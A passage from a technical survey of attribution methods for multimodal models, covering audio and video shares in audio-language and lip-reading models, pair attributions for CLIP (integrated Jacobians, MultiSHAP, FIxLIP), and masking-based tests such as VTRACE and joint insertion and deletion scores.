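|---|---|---|---|---|
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 50% | 32% | 47% |
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 23% | 47% | 21% |

MU-LLaMA has a balanced audio share but is barely more accurate than guessing among four options. Its audio scores were often spread over the whole track, and the negative scores were as strong as the positive ones. Absolute mass counts all of them, whether or not they helped the model find the answer.

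Qwen-Audio's scores were easier to interpret despite its low audio share. When the model answered that a piece contained a bell sound, the positive scores for the word "bell" clustered where the bell rings. The researchers found the same pattern in other questions about single sounds, although they examined only 13 such questions in total. Some windows unrelated to the answer, such as one with a piano note, also had high scores.

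When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its audio share rose to 73% (the paper prints "0.73%", evidently a proportion). They take this as a sign that the task strongly affects how much the model uses the audio. However, they kept the same number of audio windows as in the multiple-choice test with the worked example, and a request to describe a clip is probably much shorter than that prompt. Cutting the text to a ninth as many tokens, with the same average absolute score per token, would be enough to raise the audio share from 23% to 73%. Publishing the number of text tokens in both tests would show how much of the increase the shorter text could explain.

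### Speech recognition in noise

Cappellazzo and colleagues analysed six models that transcribe speech from a recording and a video of the speaker's lips. Three feed audio and video tokens into a language model, which receives 12.5 tokens of each type per second. The other three use cross-attention. One of them, Whisper-Flamingo, has 50 audio features and 25 video features per second, so the researchers always masked two neighbouring audio features together. They used 2,000 sampled subsets and explained the log-probability of each generated word.

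On TED talks from the LRS3 dataset, the audio share in clean conditions was 63% to 73% for most models. It fell to 39% to 46% at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The table shows the results for four of the models on LRS2, a dataset of BBC programmes.

| Model | Audio share, clean | Audio share, 0 dB | Audio share, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
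| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

Auto-AVSR hardly adapts to noise. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to its combining sound and video with fixed weights that don't depend on input quality. They also suggest that each model's balance between audio and video depends on its architecture, not the dataset, but Whisper-Flamingo is a clear exception. At −10 dB, its audio share was 88.3% on LRS2 and about 40% on LRS3, probably because its video encoder had been fine-tuned only on LRS3.

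In clean conditions, removing the video entirely left the error rate almost unchanged, even though the video's share on LRS3 was roughly 30%. Lip movements add little when all the sound is available, but the share is higher because the Shapley calculation also covers many subsets in which much of the sound is missing and the lips become useful. The share therefore doesn't predict what would happen if the camera failed during a clear recording.

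Cappellazzo and colleagues consider the audio shares at −10 dB surprisingly high and describe them as a persistent bias towards audio. Absolute mass can't establish such a bias, because it also counts noise that makes the generated word less likely. Suppose the video adds 6 to a word's log-probability and the noisy audio subtracts 4. The audio share is then 40%, although the audio only made the word less likely. Signed totals at each noise level would show whether the models still get useful information from the audio.

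Cappellazzo and colleagues also calculated shares for successive fifths of the transcript, using the 20 longest utterances. In clean conditions, the audio share rose from 65% to 71% in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% in Omni-AVSR, while in AV-HuBERT it varied by less than 3 points. In noise, the first two models relied least on audio around the middle of the transcript. They suggest that the words already transcribed help the model interpret noisy sound later. A single share for the whole utterance would not show these changes.

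They also found that early sounds and lip movements mostly affect early words, and late ones late words. The pattern weakens in noise but doesn't disappear. Each stretch of sound has large scores for only a few words, so its scores are less likely to cancel across the transcript. Whether signs are removed before or after averaging therefore probably matters less here than in a chat answer, where the same question token can affect every word.

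### Frames, questions and answer options

Pollard and Wray explain the logit of the correct answer letter, so they have nothing to combine across words. They treat each frame as one unit because they consider it the smallest piece of a video that is meaningful to a person, and they separate the question from the answer options because the two serve different purposes. They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets, which took about 7,200 GPU hours. The table gives results for five of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos.

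| Model | Frames | Video share of totals | Video share of averages per unit | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 both lose 26 points of accuracy without the video, yet when attributions are summed, one model's video share is twice the other's. When attributions are averaged, InternVideo has by far the highest video share, but it loses only 14 points without the video. Neither share is a good guide to how much these models need the video to answer correctly.

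The share of averages depends on how densely the model samples the video, although Pollard and Wray present it as independent of the length of each modality. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and share the credit for it. If VideoLLaMA3 had the same total video score from 90 frames instead of 180, the average per frame would double and the video's share of the averages would rise from 14% to about 25%. Low scores for individual frames in models with long inputs are therefore weak evidence that the models undervalue video.

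The answer options make up the largest share of the totals in all five models, from 44% to 75%. Hiding the question made little difference on EgoSchema, and four of the six models did slightly better without it. Pollard and Wray conclude that such tests mostly measure whether a model can match a video to one of several detailed descriptions.

Pollard and Wray then added wrong options taken from other questions. As the number of options grew, the average score of the option words fell relative to that of the frames, which they interpret as a larger contribution from the video. But low-scoring irrelevant options also lower the average by themselves. With ten extra options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 40 points instead of 26 on EgoSchema, and by 15 points instead of 20 on LVBench, a set of questions about very long videos. Much of the change on EgoSchema occurs because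 the chance of guessing correctly falls from 20% to about 7%. Without the video, the model was 24 points above chance with the original options and 21 points above with the extra ones.

Both versions of the share discard the signs of the frame scores, which contain useful information. When Pollard and Wray hid only the frames with negative scores, about 35% of frames on average, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on 50 EgoSchema questions rose from 70% to 82%, or six more correct answers. When they hid the frames with positive scores, it fell to 64%, or three fewer than the original. The scores explain the logit of the correct letter, so choosing which frames to hide requires knowing the answer.

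## Attributing CLIP's similarity score to pairs of words and patches

CLIP's score is the dot product of an image vector and a text vector, so a patch's effect on the score depends on the caption. A patch that shows a car raises the score for "an SUV in a car park" and may lower it for "a pile of suitcases". If each patch gets only one number, that number is the sum of the patch's effects with every word in the caption, so positive and negative effects cancel.

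### Equal shares from a product

Suppose the score is zero whenever the photograph or the caption is uninformative, and s otherwise. In a two-player Shapley calculation, the input added first contributes 0 and the other contributes s, so averaging over both orders gives each s/2. Integrated gradients gives the same result for s = a·b with zero vectors as the baseline. At position α on the path, the gradient with respect to a is αb, which averages b/2 over the path, so a gets a·b/2, and by symmetry so does b.

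A text share of 50% therefore follows from the multiplication alone. A model whose image encoder distinguishes every make of car gets the same share as one that can only tell vehicles from furniture. This may explain much of CLIP's measured text share of 50.7%. But MM-SHAP doesn't guarantee an even split, because its players are single words and patches, it removes the signs of their contributions, and CLIP's score for a blacked-out photograph need not be zero.

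### From two encoders to a table of pairs

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) computes pair attributions, each of which scores the joint effect of one text token and one image patch. This avoids dividing the product between the modalities.

Let a be the photograph, b the caption, r_a a black image and r_b a caption of padding tokens. The image encoder g and the text encoder h each include the step that scales the vector to length one, so the similarity is f(a, b) = g(a)·h(b). The method explains this combination of four scores:

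$$D=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

The first two terms give the effect of replacing the black image with the photograph when the caption is present. The last two subtract the same effect measured with padding in place of the caption. For the earlier invented logits for the question and photograph, D is 8 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 4, the part of the logit that appears only when both are present.

Moeller and colleagues derive the pair scores from a double integral, but for a dot product there is a shorter route, because D factorises:

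$$D=\bigl[g(a)-g(r_a)\bigr]\cdot\bigl[h(b)-h(r_b)\bigr]$$

Each bracket is a change in one encoder's output between baseline and input, so the completeness argument for integrated gradients applies to every output dimension k:

$$g_k(a)-g_k(r_a)=\sum_i (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki},\qquad J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\bigl(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A Jacobian is the table of gradients of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Its average along the straight line, J^a, is the integrated Jacobian, and J^b is the equivalent for the text encoder. Multiplying the two brackets gives one score for each image feature i and text feature j:

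$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Bigl(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Bigr)(b-r_b)_j,\qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=D$$

Summing over the embedding dimensions of each patch and each token gives one signed score per pair without changing the total. In their experiments, Moeller and colleagues use 50 integration steps. They start from the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, so the "patches" and "words" are vectors that already contain a good deal of context.

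### The exact total

Apart from the step error, the pair attributions sum to D. They sum to the similarity only if f(r_a, b) + f(a, r_b) − f(r_a, r_b) is zero, which is true when all three scores are zero. Moeller and colleagues assume that these scores are approximately zero, because the black image and the padding are meant to be uninformative.

CLIP doesn't guarantee that similarities involving a baseline are zero, since it scales the black image's vector to length one like any other. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the photograph and caption, 0.18 for the black image and caption, 0.15 for the photograph and padding, and 0.20 for the black image and padding. The pair attributions then sum to 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.17, a little over half the original similarity. The difference could be calculated from three extra similarity scores per example.

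Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, made attributions add up exactly to the similarity score in models that compare two sentences. They subtracted the baseline's vector from every sentence's vector, so that the baseline became zero, and replaced cosine similarity with a dot product. These changes altered the scores, so they had to fine-tune the models again. Their best adjusted model reached a correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for the standard version (100 would be perfect).

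The score of such a shifted model has the same form as D. When the later method runs on an unmodified CLIP, it therefore attributes a shifted score exactly, and its attributions are approximate only when treated as attributions of CLIP's own score. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that exact and approximate attributions correlate well for text models. This may not hold for CLIP, which has a different baseline for each modality.

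The 2023 experiments also show that a late layer is convenient because it needs fewer steps to reach a small error. In one sentence encoder, scores at the ninth layer missed the total by about 0.005 with 50 steps. The seventh layer took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and at earlier layers the error had not settled even after 2,500.

### The need for separate encoders

The two Jacobians can be computed separately only because CLIP's image vector doesn't depend on the caption and its text vector doesn't depend on the photograph. In LXMERT, cross-attention makes the object vectors depend on the words.

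The four-term difference still exists for such a model, and a double integral of second derivatives divides it among pairs, but the integral no longer splits into two. With 50 steps for each input, the calculation would need second derivatives at 2,500 combinations of partly restored photographs and captions, whereas 50 points per encoder are enough for CLIP.

### Two words and two patches

A small example shows what pair attributions add. Let the image vector be the sum of two patch vectors, (4, −2) for the car and (−3, 2) for the luggage. Let the text vector be the sum of two word vectors, (1, 0) for "SUV" and (0, 1) for "luggage". The baselines are zero vectors, and we do not scale the vectors to length one. The image vector is then (1, 0), the text vector is (1, 1), and their dot product, the score, is 1. Because both encoders are linear, each pair attribution is the dot product of a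 word vector and a patch vector.

| | Car patch | Luggage patch | Word total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUV" | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| "luggage" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The word "luggage" matches the luggage patch and mismatches the car patch, and the two effects cancel. Removing the word from the caption leaves the score at 1, so masking one input at a time would give it an attribution of zero. But adding "luggage" to the caption raises the score from −3 to −1 when the car patch is hidden, and lowers it from 4 to 2 when the luggage patch is hidden.

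Adding up a row gives the word's integrated-gradients score with the photograph minus its score with the black image, even when the encoders are nonlinear. Adding up a column gives the equivalent for a patch. A single-feature method could therefore produce the same totals, which lose all information specific to the pairs.

The word totals sum to 1, and so do the patch totals, so adding both sets would count every pair twice. Ordinary integrated gradients on all four features avoids this by halving the totals, which gives 0.5 and 0 for the words and 1 and −0.5 for the patches. The text share is then 50% using signed sums and 25% using sums of absolute values. The pair table doesn't give separate text and image shares, because every entry belongs to both a word and a patch.

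### Tests on photographs with marked objects

Moeller and colleagues tested whether CLIP connects a word with the right part of a photograph. They used captioned photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects. For each object named in the caption, they added up the pair attributions of the words that name it, which gave a total for each patch. They then checked whether the patch with the highest total lay inside the object's box, and how much of the positive attribution fell inside it.

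The table shows the results for OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO.

| Method | Positive attribution inside the box (median) | Highest-scored patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 72.3% | 79.0% |
| InteractionCAM | 38.6% | 54.6% |
| Product of hidden word and patch vectors | 29.8% | 38.1% |
| InteractionLIME | 27.9% | 34.9% |
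| Product of final word and patch vectors | 18.1% | 21.4% |

InteractionCAM uses the same formula, but with zero baselines and a single step at the actual input. The comparison therefore supports averaging gradients along the path, although the baselines also differ. InteractionLIME fits a simple model of word-patch products to CLIP's scores for 1,000 masked versions of the input. Moeller and colleagues suspect that 1,000 versions are too few for so many patches, because InteractionLIME ranked the words about as well as their own method did.

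A large box can contain the highest-scored patch by chance, and the comparison doesn't include a random-patch baseline. The gap between methods is still too large for box size to explain, since all of them were tested on the same boxes.

Results depended heavily on the model's training data. For an open-source CLIP trained on the LAION collection, the median share inside the box was 49.4%, rising to 71.1% after fine-tuning on MSCOCO captions. The fine-tuning only trained the model to match whole captions to whole images, without using the boxes. Before fine-tuning, the average share ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards.

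In photographs with two different objects, the attribution between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's similarity score, but in about a third of cases it doesn't.

In another test, the researchers replaced an object's name in the caption with a plausible wrong one. On a hand-checked MSCOCO sample, this lowered both the similarity and the attribution to the object's box in 95.2% of cases. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution to the box in 74.1%. So in at least 15% of these cases, the similarity fell while the attribution to the box did not.

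Moeller and colleagues also examined about 200 failures for each of three models, defined as objects whose box contained less than 20% of the positive attribution. They sorted them into five categories:

- scenes whose contents usually occur together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- attributions that spill slightly over the edge of the box
- objects that are partly hidden
- objects the model mistakes for something else
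- difficult or unusual scenes

The first category accounts for about half of the failures in all three models. When the caption mentions a racket, box tests count a high score for the tennis court as an error. The score may still accurately reflect what CLIP learned, since rackets and tennis courts usually appear together in its training data.

### Predicting where people look

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses the same pair attributions to reproduce a psychology experiment from 1999. Participants saw a scene with a boy, a cake and some toys. When they heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they looked at anything movable.

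The study applies integrated Jacobians to four CLIP models and the 18 original scenes, each with two sentences. At each word, it adds up the attributions of all words so far and compares the target object's total with those of the other objects. After removing negative scores and rescaling the rest, the study found that, before the noun, a verb such as "eat" raised the target's lead over the other objects by 0.27 more than a verb such as "move". Once the noun was included, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. A comparison that used only CLIP's text encoder and the objects' names found a much weaker, non-significant trend.

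The study's design limits this conclusion in two ways. First, CLIP may just associate "eat" with cakes, as the study acknowledges, and the human data can't rule out the same explanation for people. Second, the study encodes the complete sentence before splitting the scores by word, so the score for "eat" may depend on the noun that follows it. The vector for "eat" contains nothing about "cake", because CLIP's text encoder computes each word's vector only from that word and earlier ones. But the final text vector comes from the end of the sentence, and its gradient with respect to "eat" can depend on the noun. Encoding each partial sentence separately would remove this possibility.

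The study's tests of other normalisations leave it unclear whether the negative scores are the problem. With raw scores, none of the four models showed a significant effect before the noun, and the researchers conclude that negative attributions are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. However, three models did show the effect when the researchers shifted all objects' scores so that the lowest became zero, then rescaled them. Adding the same number to every object's score can't change the target's lead over the others, so the improvement must come from the rescaling, which stops a few sentences with very large attributions from dominating the average. Rescaling the signed scores without a shift, for example by the sum of their absolute values, would test the two explanations separately.

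### Pair scores from masking

Masking can also produce pair scores. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, use the Shapley interaction index. For a patch i, a word j and a set S of other visible features, they compute

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

Δ is the four-term difference for one patch and one word instead of the whole photograph and caption. The index averages Δ over many sets S. In the example with two words and two patches, Δ is the same for every S, so the index gives 4, −3, −2 and 2, the same values as the integrated Jacobians.

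The two methods differ when more than two features must act together. Suppose the score is 1 only when both words and both patches are present, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives ⅓ to each of the four word-patch pairs, which adds up to 4/3. Integrated Jacobians give ¼ to each, which adds up to 1. (The formula in *MultiSHAP* has an extra factor of ½ that the paper's sampling estimate omits.) If a model only adds a text score to an image score, both methods give every pair a score of zero, whatever the output.

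Wang and Wang don't claim that their pair scores sum to the output, and their published totals give reason not to assume so. For a photograph of a baby holding a banana and its correct caption, CLIP's positive pair scores total 55.05 and its negative ones 41.38, for a net total of 13.67. The paper defines the output as a cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1.

They summarise each example by its synergy ratio, the positive total divided by the absolute total. For the banana photograph, it was 0.57 with the correct caption and 0.47 with a caption about a watermelon. Averages over four datasets ranged from 0.52 to 0.56. Random errors that favour neither sign would give 0.5, so repeated runs on the same examples would help show how much of each ratio is noise. Correct answers can also have low ratios. A model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41, because many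 patches, including those of the white dog, had negative scores.

The method's main advantage is that it works on any model a researcher can query with masked inputs, including models with cross-attention. Its disadvantage is that it is slow, because the number of model runs grows with the number of patches times the number of words. With 49 patches, one example took 17.5 seconds on a laptop using 32 sampled sets and 70 seconds using 128.

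Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the cost for models with separate encoders. If they mask the photograph in 200 ways and the caption in 200 ways, 400 encoder runs give 40,000 similarity scores, because every masked photograph can be compared with every masked caption. Their method, FIxLIP, then fits a formula to these scores:

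$$v(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

M is the set of visible features, e₀ is a constant, e_i is the score of a single feature, and e_ij is the score of a pair. A pair can be two words, two patches, or a word and a patch. Together, the terms approximate the similarity for both masked and unmasked inputs, so a researcher can measure how well the explanation fits.

Each feature stays visible with probability p, and a higher p avoids heavily masked photographs unlike CLIP's training data. The choice of p also affects single-feature scores, which Baniecki and colleagues obtain by adding p times a feature's pair scores to its own term. In the example with two words and two patches, p = 0.5 gives the same halves as integrated gradients. With p = 0.7, the single-feature scores add up to 1.4, although the similarity is 1.

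Even with efficient sampling, the large number of pairs is a problem. A photograph with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 join a patch to a token. Baniecki and colleagues therefore sometimes fit only the patch-token pairs, or only the pairs among the 72 features with the largest individual scores. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to a medical version of CLIP.

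### Synergy, redundancy and conflict

A negative interaction can mean that a word and a patch contradict each other, or that they supply the same evidence, so the second adds nothing. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate score for redundancy. This score is averaged over sampled sets of other features, and it is high when a pair's joint effect is positive and close to the larger of the two single effects. The table shows both scores for four invented cases in which no other features are visible.

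| Case | Neither | Word only | Patch only | Both | Interaction | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The patch weakens the word | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Only the word matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The redundancy score separates the second case from the third, which the interaction can't do. But it also gives the maximum score to the last case, where the patch has no effect, because it uses only the larger single effect. Using the smaller effect instead would give that case a score of zero.

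Kim and colleagues reduce the risk by scoring only features that already rank highly in their own modality. This also reduces computation, as does sampling only four sets per pair. Their method needs a new layer, with separate parts for synergy, redundancy and each modality alone, trained on top of fixed image and text encoders. It therefore doesn't explain an existing model.

One test of the scores masked pairs in a model that predicts film genres from posters and plot summaries. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.9% without masking. It fell to 57.0% when random pairs of important features were masked and to 56.0% when the pairs with the highest synergy were masked. In the same comparison for redundancy, it fell to 61.4% with random pairs and 59.3% with the highest-scoring pairs. Most of the drop therefore comes from removing important features, whichever way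 they are paired. The further drop of one or two points is weak evidence for the pair scores, especially as it comes from a single trained model.

The four pair methods differ in what their scores add up to:

| Method | Sum of the scores | Main cost | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | The four-term difference | Gradients at about 50 points per encoder | Separate encoders |
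| FIxLIP | The output, approximately, if single scores and the constant are included | Encoder runs on masked inputs, then a fit | Any, but much faster with separate encoders |
| *MultiSHAP* | No fixed total | Model runs for every pair and sampled set | Any |
| Kim and colleagues | No fixed total | Training a layer, then runs for selected pairs | Only models with that layer |

Partial information decomposition measures synergy and redundancy differently, by dividing the information that two inputs carry about an answer into four parts. Redundancy is available from either input, synergy is available only from the combination, and the other two parts are each unique to one input. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) defines these parts so that they sum to the total predictive information. They describe how well the inputs predict answers, so they can't be added up to explain the logit of "SUV"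 for one photograph.

Like the interaction index, a single net score for joint information can't separate synergy from shared information (redundancy). *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) computes such a score for individual attention heads and explains that a negative value means redundancy outweighs synergy. Separating the two requires an independent estimate of redundancy.

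Some studies report only how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between whole modalities. *InfMasking* (2026), a training method meant to increase synergy, uses one such measure, InterSHAP. The interaction share rose from 5.3% to 9.3% on a humour-detection dataset and from 1.2% to 1.7% on medical records. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also found little synergy between sound and video, even for questions designed to require both.

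These low figures can't be compared directly with a figure for CLIP. If neither an image nor a caption has any effect without the other, CLIP's entire score is interaction by construction, even when the model matches them badly.

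## Using masking to rescale and test attribution scores

Pair scores avoid dividing credit between text and image, but many applications need a single list that ranks patches and words together. Methods that trace attention tend to rank words above patches. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture, but two of these methods rank no image patches in their top ten tokens. Much of the ranking consists of option letters, punctuation and question words. VTRACE, which the paper introduced in September 2026, masks all of each modality in turn to estimate how much it matters, then scales the image scores to match these estimates.

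### Scaling the image scores

VTRACE starts with the vectors that tokens pass to one another through attention. After subtracting the average for the sending token's modality, it scores each pair by how well the sender's vector lines up with the total update to the receiver, and sets negative scores to zero. If Ŵ is the table of these direct scores, divided by the largest of them, the table for all routes is

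$$R=\gamma\hat W+\gamma^2\hat W^2+\gamma^3\hat W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1}-I$$

Each entry of Ŵ² adds up the routes between two tokens that pass through one other token, such as a word in the model's reasoning. The factor γ can give longer routes less weight, but it is 1 by default. The series is finite because each token passes information only to later ones.

Longer routes make a large difference to the image. According to *Tracing the Evidence*, the image gets 0.7% of the answer's total score from direct routes alone, 6.2% with routes of up to eight steps, and 8.5% with all routes. (No score is negative, so signed sums and absolute mass give the same shares.)

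To rescale the scores, VTRACE keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how far its log-probability drops when padding vectors replace the image, the text or both. If the three drops are D_I, D_T and D_B, the two-player Shapley values are

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12(D_I+D_B-D_T),\qquad \phi_T=\tfrac12(D_T+D_B-D_I)$$

Suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 4 for the text and 4 for both. The image's value is then 1 and the text's is 3, so the image's signed share is 25%.

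VTRACE then multiplies every image score by

$$\lambda=\frac{\phi_I}{\phi_T}\cdot\frac{\text{total of text scores}}{\text{total of image scores}}$$

If the original scores total 2 for the image and 18 for the text, λ is ⅓ × 9 = 3. The image total rises to 6, which is 25% of the new total of 24. A patch with a score of 0.5 rises to 1.5 and now ranks above a word with a score of 1. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the patches among themselves or the order of the words, so it can't correct a poor ranking within one modality.

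The calculation fails if a modality's value is negative. If masking the image made the response more likely, with D_I = −1 and the other drops still 4, the image's value would be −0.5. A negative λ would reverse the ranking of the patches. VTRACE therefore keeps the original scores if either modality's value or total token score is zero or negative.

This rule makes the image's total score jump near D_I = 0. With D_I = 0.02, the image's value is 0.01 and rescaling cuts its total from 2 to about 0.05. With D_I = −0.02, the total stays at 2. An image that slightly lowers the probability of the response therefore keeps 10% of the total score, while one that slightly raises it gets almost nothing. Setting the image scores to zero when D_I is negative would remove the jump, but the patches could no longer be ranked.

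The values also depend on keeping the response fixed. Once the response contains the words "there are two dogs", later words stay likely even without the picture, so the drop can understate how much the picture mattered.

### Insertion and deletion tests

The earlier tests on LXMERT that removed the highest-scored tokens first were deletion tests. An insertion test starts with everything masked and restores the tokens in the same order. The area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

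Suppose a photograph has four patches, and the model's confidence in "SUV" is 0.9 while the car patch is visible and 0.1 otherwise. If a method ranks the car patch first, the deletion area is 0.2 and the insertion area is 0.8. If it ranks the car patch last, the two figures swap.

*Tracing the Evidence* ran both tests with Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks. It compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including AttnLRP but not integrated gradients. When only patches were masked and restored, VTRACE's insertion area was on average 6.8% higher than that of the best other method on each benchmark, and its deletion area was 9.3% lower. With patches and words ranked together, the differences were 7.1% and 18.0%. On three other models, VTRACE also did best in all but a few tests, where it was narrowly behind.

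The paper also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Image and text, insertion | Image and text, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Modality averages not subtracted | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct routes only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Image scores not rescaled | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

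Rescaling helps only a little, while tracing indirect routes makes a large difference. Part of the small gain from rescaling is to be expected, because the tests resemble the way VTRACE sets the scale. Both mask inputs and measure the probability of the response, though the tests blur parts of the image instead of inserting padding vectors.

Insertion and deletion areas depend only on the order of the tokens. A variant of the tests in the same paper also checks the sizes of the scores. If the first group of tokens has 40% of the absolute mass but masking it causes 60% of the total drop, the variant adds a penalty of 0.2 at that step. With patches and words together, VTRACE's advantage grew to 18.4% for insertion and 29.6% for deletion. This variant is more relevant to modality shares than the ordinary tests, but it checks the scores of mixed groups of tokens, not the total for each modality.

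All these tests rescale each curve so that it runs from 1 for the original input to 0 for the fully masked one. If masking the entire image lowers the model's output from 0.90 to 0.89, rescaling stretches that drop of 0.01 to fill the whole range. The area then depends on tiny fluctuations in the output, but an average over samples gives this sample the same weight as one in which the image decided the answer.

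### Redundant text and images

Without this rescaling, the curve stays nearly flat whenever the image makes little difference on its own. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, give an example with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They treated a human-drawn box around the racket as a perfect explanation and masked the patches inside it first. The model's confidence hardly changed, so the box got a very poor deletion score.

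They blame redundancy between the text and the image. A model can answer from the question alone if, say, most questions about tennis rackets in the training data came with a picture of one. In the extreme case, the model is fully confident with either the image or the text alone. Masking patches then never lowers its confidence, so every ranking, whether random or perfect, gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible. Every ranking also gets an insertion area of 1, the best possible, because the text is visible from the start.

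The curve would also be flat if the model didn't use the racket. The model might have answered from the question alone or from the tennis court elsewhere in the picture. In that case, the box is a poor explanation of the answer, and its low score is correct.

Ky and colleagues compared nine attribution methods, including random scores, on three small vision-language models and three datasets. They ranked the methods once by masking only the image and once by masking only the text. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.50 on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, but with nine methods even that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

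They interpret the disagreement as a failure of the tests, but some disagreement would be reasonable because a method can be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are stronger evidence that the tests fail. When only the image was masked, the insertion area minus the deletion area was between −0.008 and 0.008 for every method on every dataset, so the test could not distinguish any of them from random scores.

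### A joint test

Ky and colleagues propose to mask both modalities together and apart, and to combine the results in the four-term difference from the previous section. For deletion, this is

$$f(I_{-k},T_{-k})-f(I_{-k},T)-f(I,T_{-k})+f(I,T)$$

where f is the probability of the model's original answer, and I₋ₖ and T₋ₖ are the image and text without the highest-scored fraction k of their tokens. A matching formula for insertion starts with both inputs masked and restores the highest-scored tokens. The final score averages the two over all values of k.

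The table applies the joint test to three invented models in which only one patch and one word can affect the output. It assumes the input has so many tokens that masking one covers a negligible part of the curve.

| The output is 1 if | Image-only deletion area, perfect ranking | Joint score, perfect ranking | Joint score, important tokens last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the patch and the word are visible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
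| Either one is visible | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The word is visible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The joint score separates the second model from the third, which image-only deletion can't do. But in the redundant case that motivated the test, a perfect ranking gets −1 and the worst ranking gets 0. The test therefore rewards methods for finding patches and words that depend on each other. It shouldn't be used as a general measure of whether a ranking reflects the model, especially on questions that can be answered from the text alone.

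The paper compared the joint score with the exact Shapley interaction index on 200 image-question pairs, with the tokens grouped into eight players. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the joint score took 11 seconds per pair to compute, while the exact index took 281. The joint score is therefore a good approximation of the interaction index, which also penalises redundancy.

The average joint scores over all models and datasets were close together:

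| Method | Joint score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.099 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM and TAM, designed for vision-language models | 0.081 |
| Random scores | 0.073 |

Random attribution scores reached over 70% of the best result, so most of the joint score comes from the model and the question, regardless of the ranking. The best methods beat random scores by about 0.03, which is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation across samples (0.10 to 0.14). Integrated gradients ran with only 5 steps, which may have lowered its score.

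### Object tokens and integrated gradients

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) used masking to find where LLaVA stores information about an object. They also compared the tokens at the object's position with those that integrated gradients ranked highest.

They chose simple photographs in which the object covered about 2–4% of the image. They kept only those where the model identified the object in the original but missed it when noise covered the object. They then replaced selected image tokens, at the input to the language model, with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs. Three tests followed:

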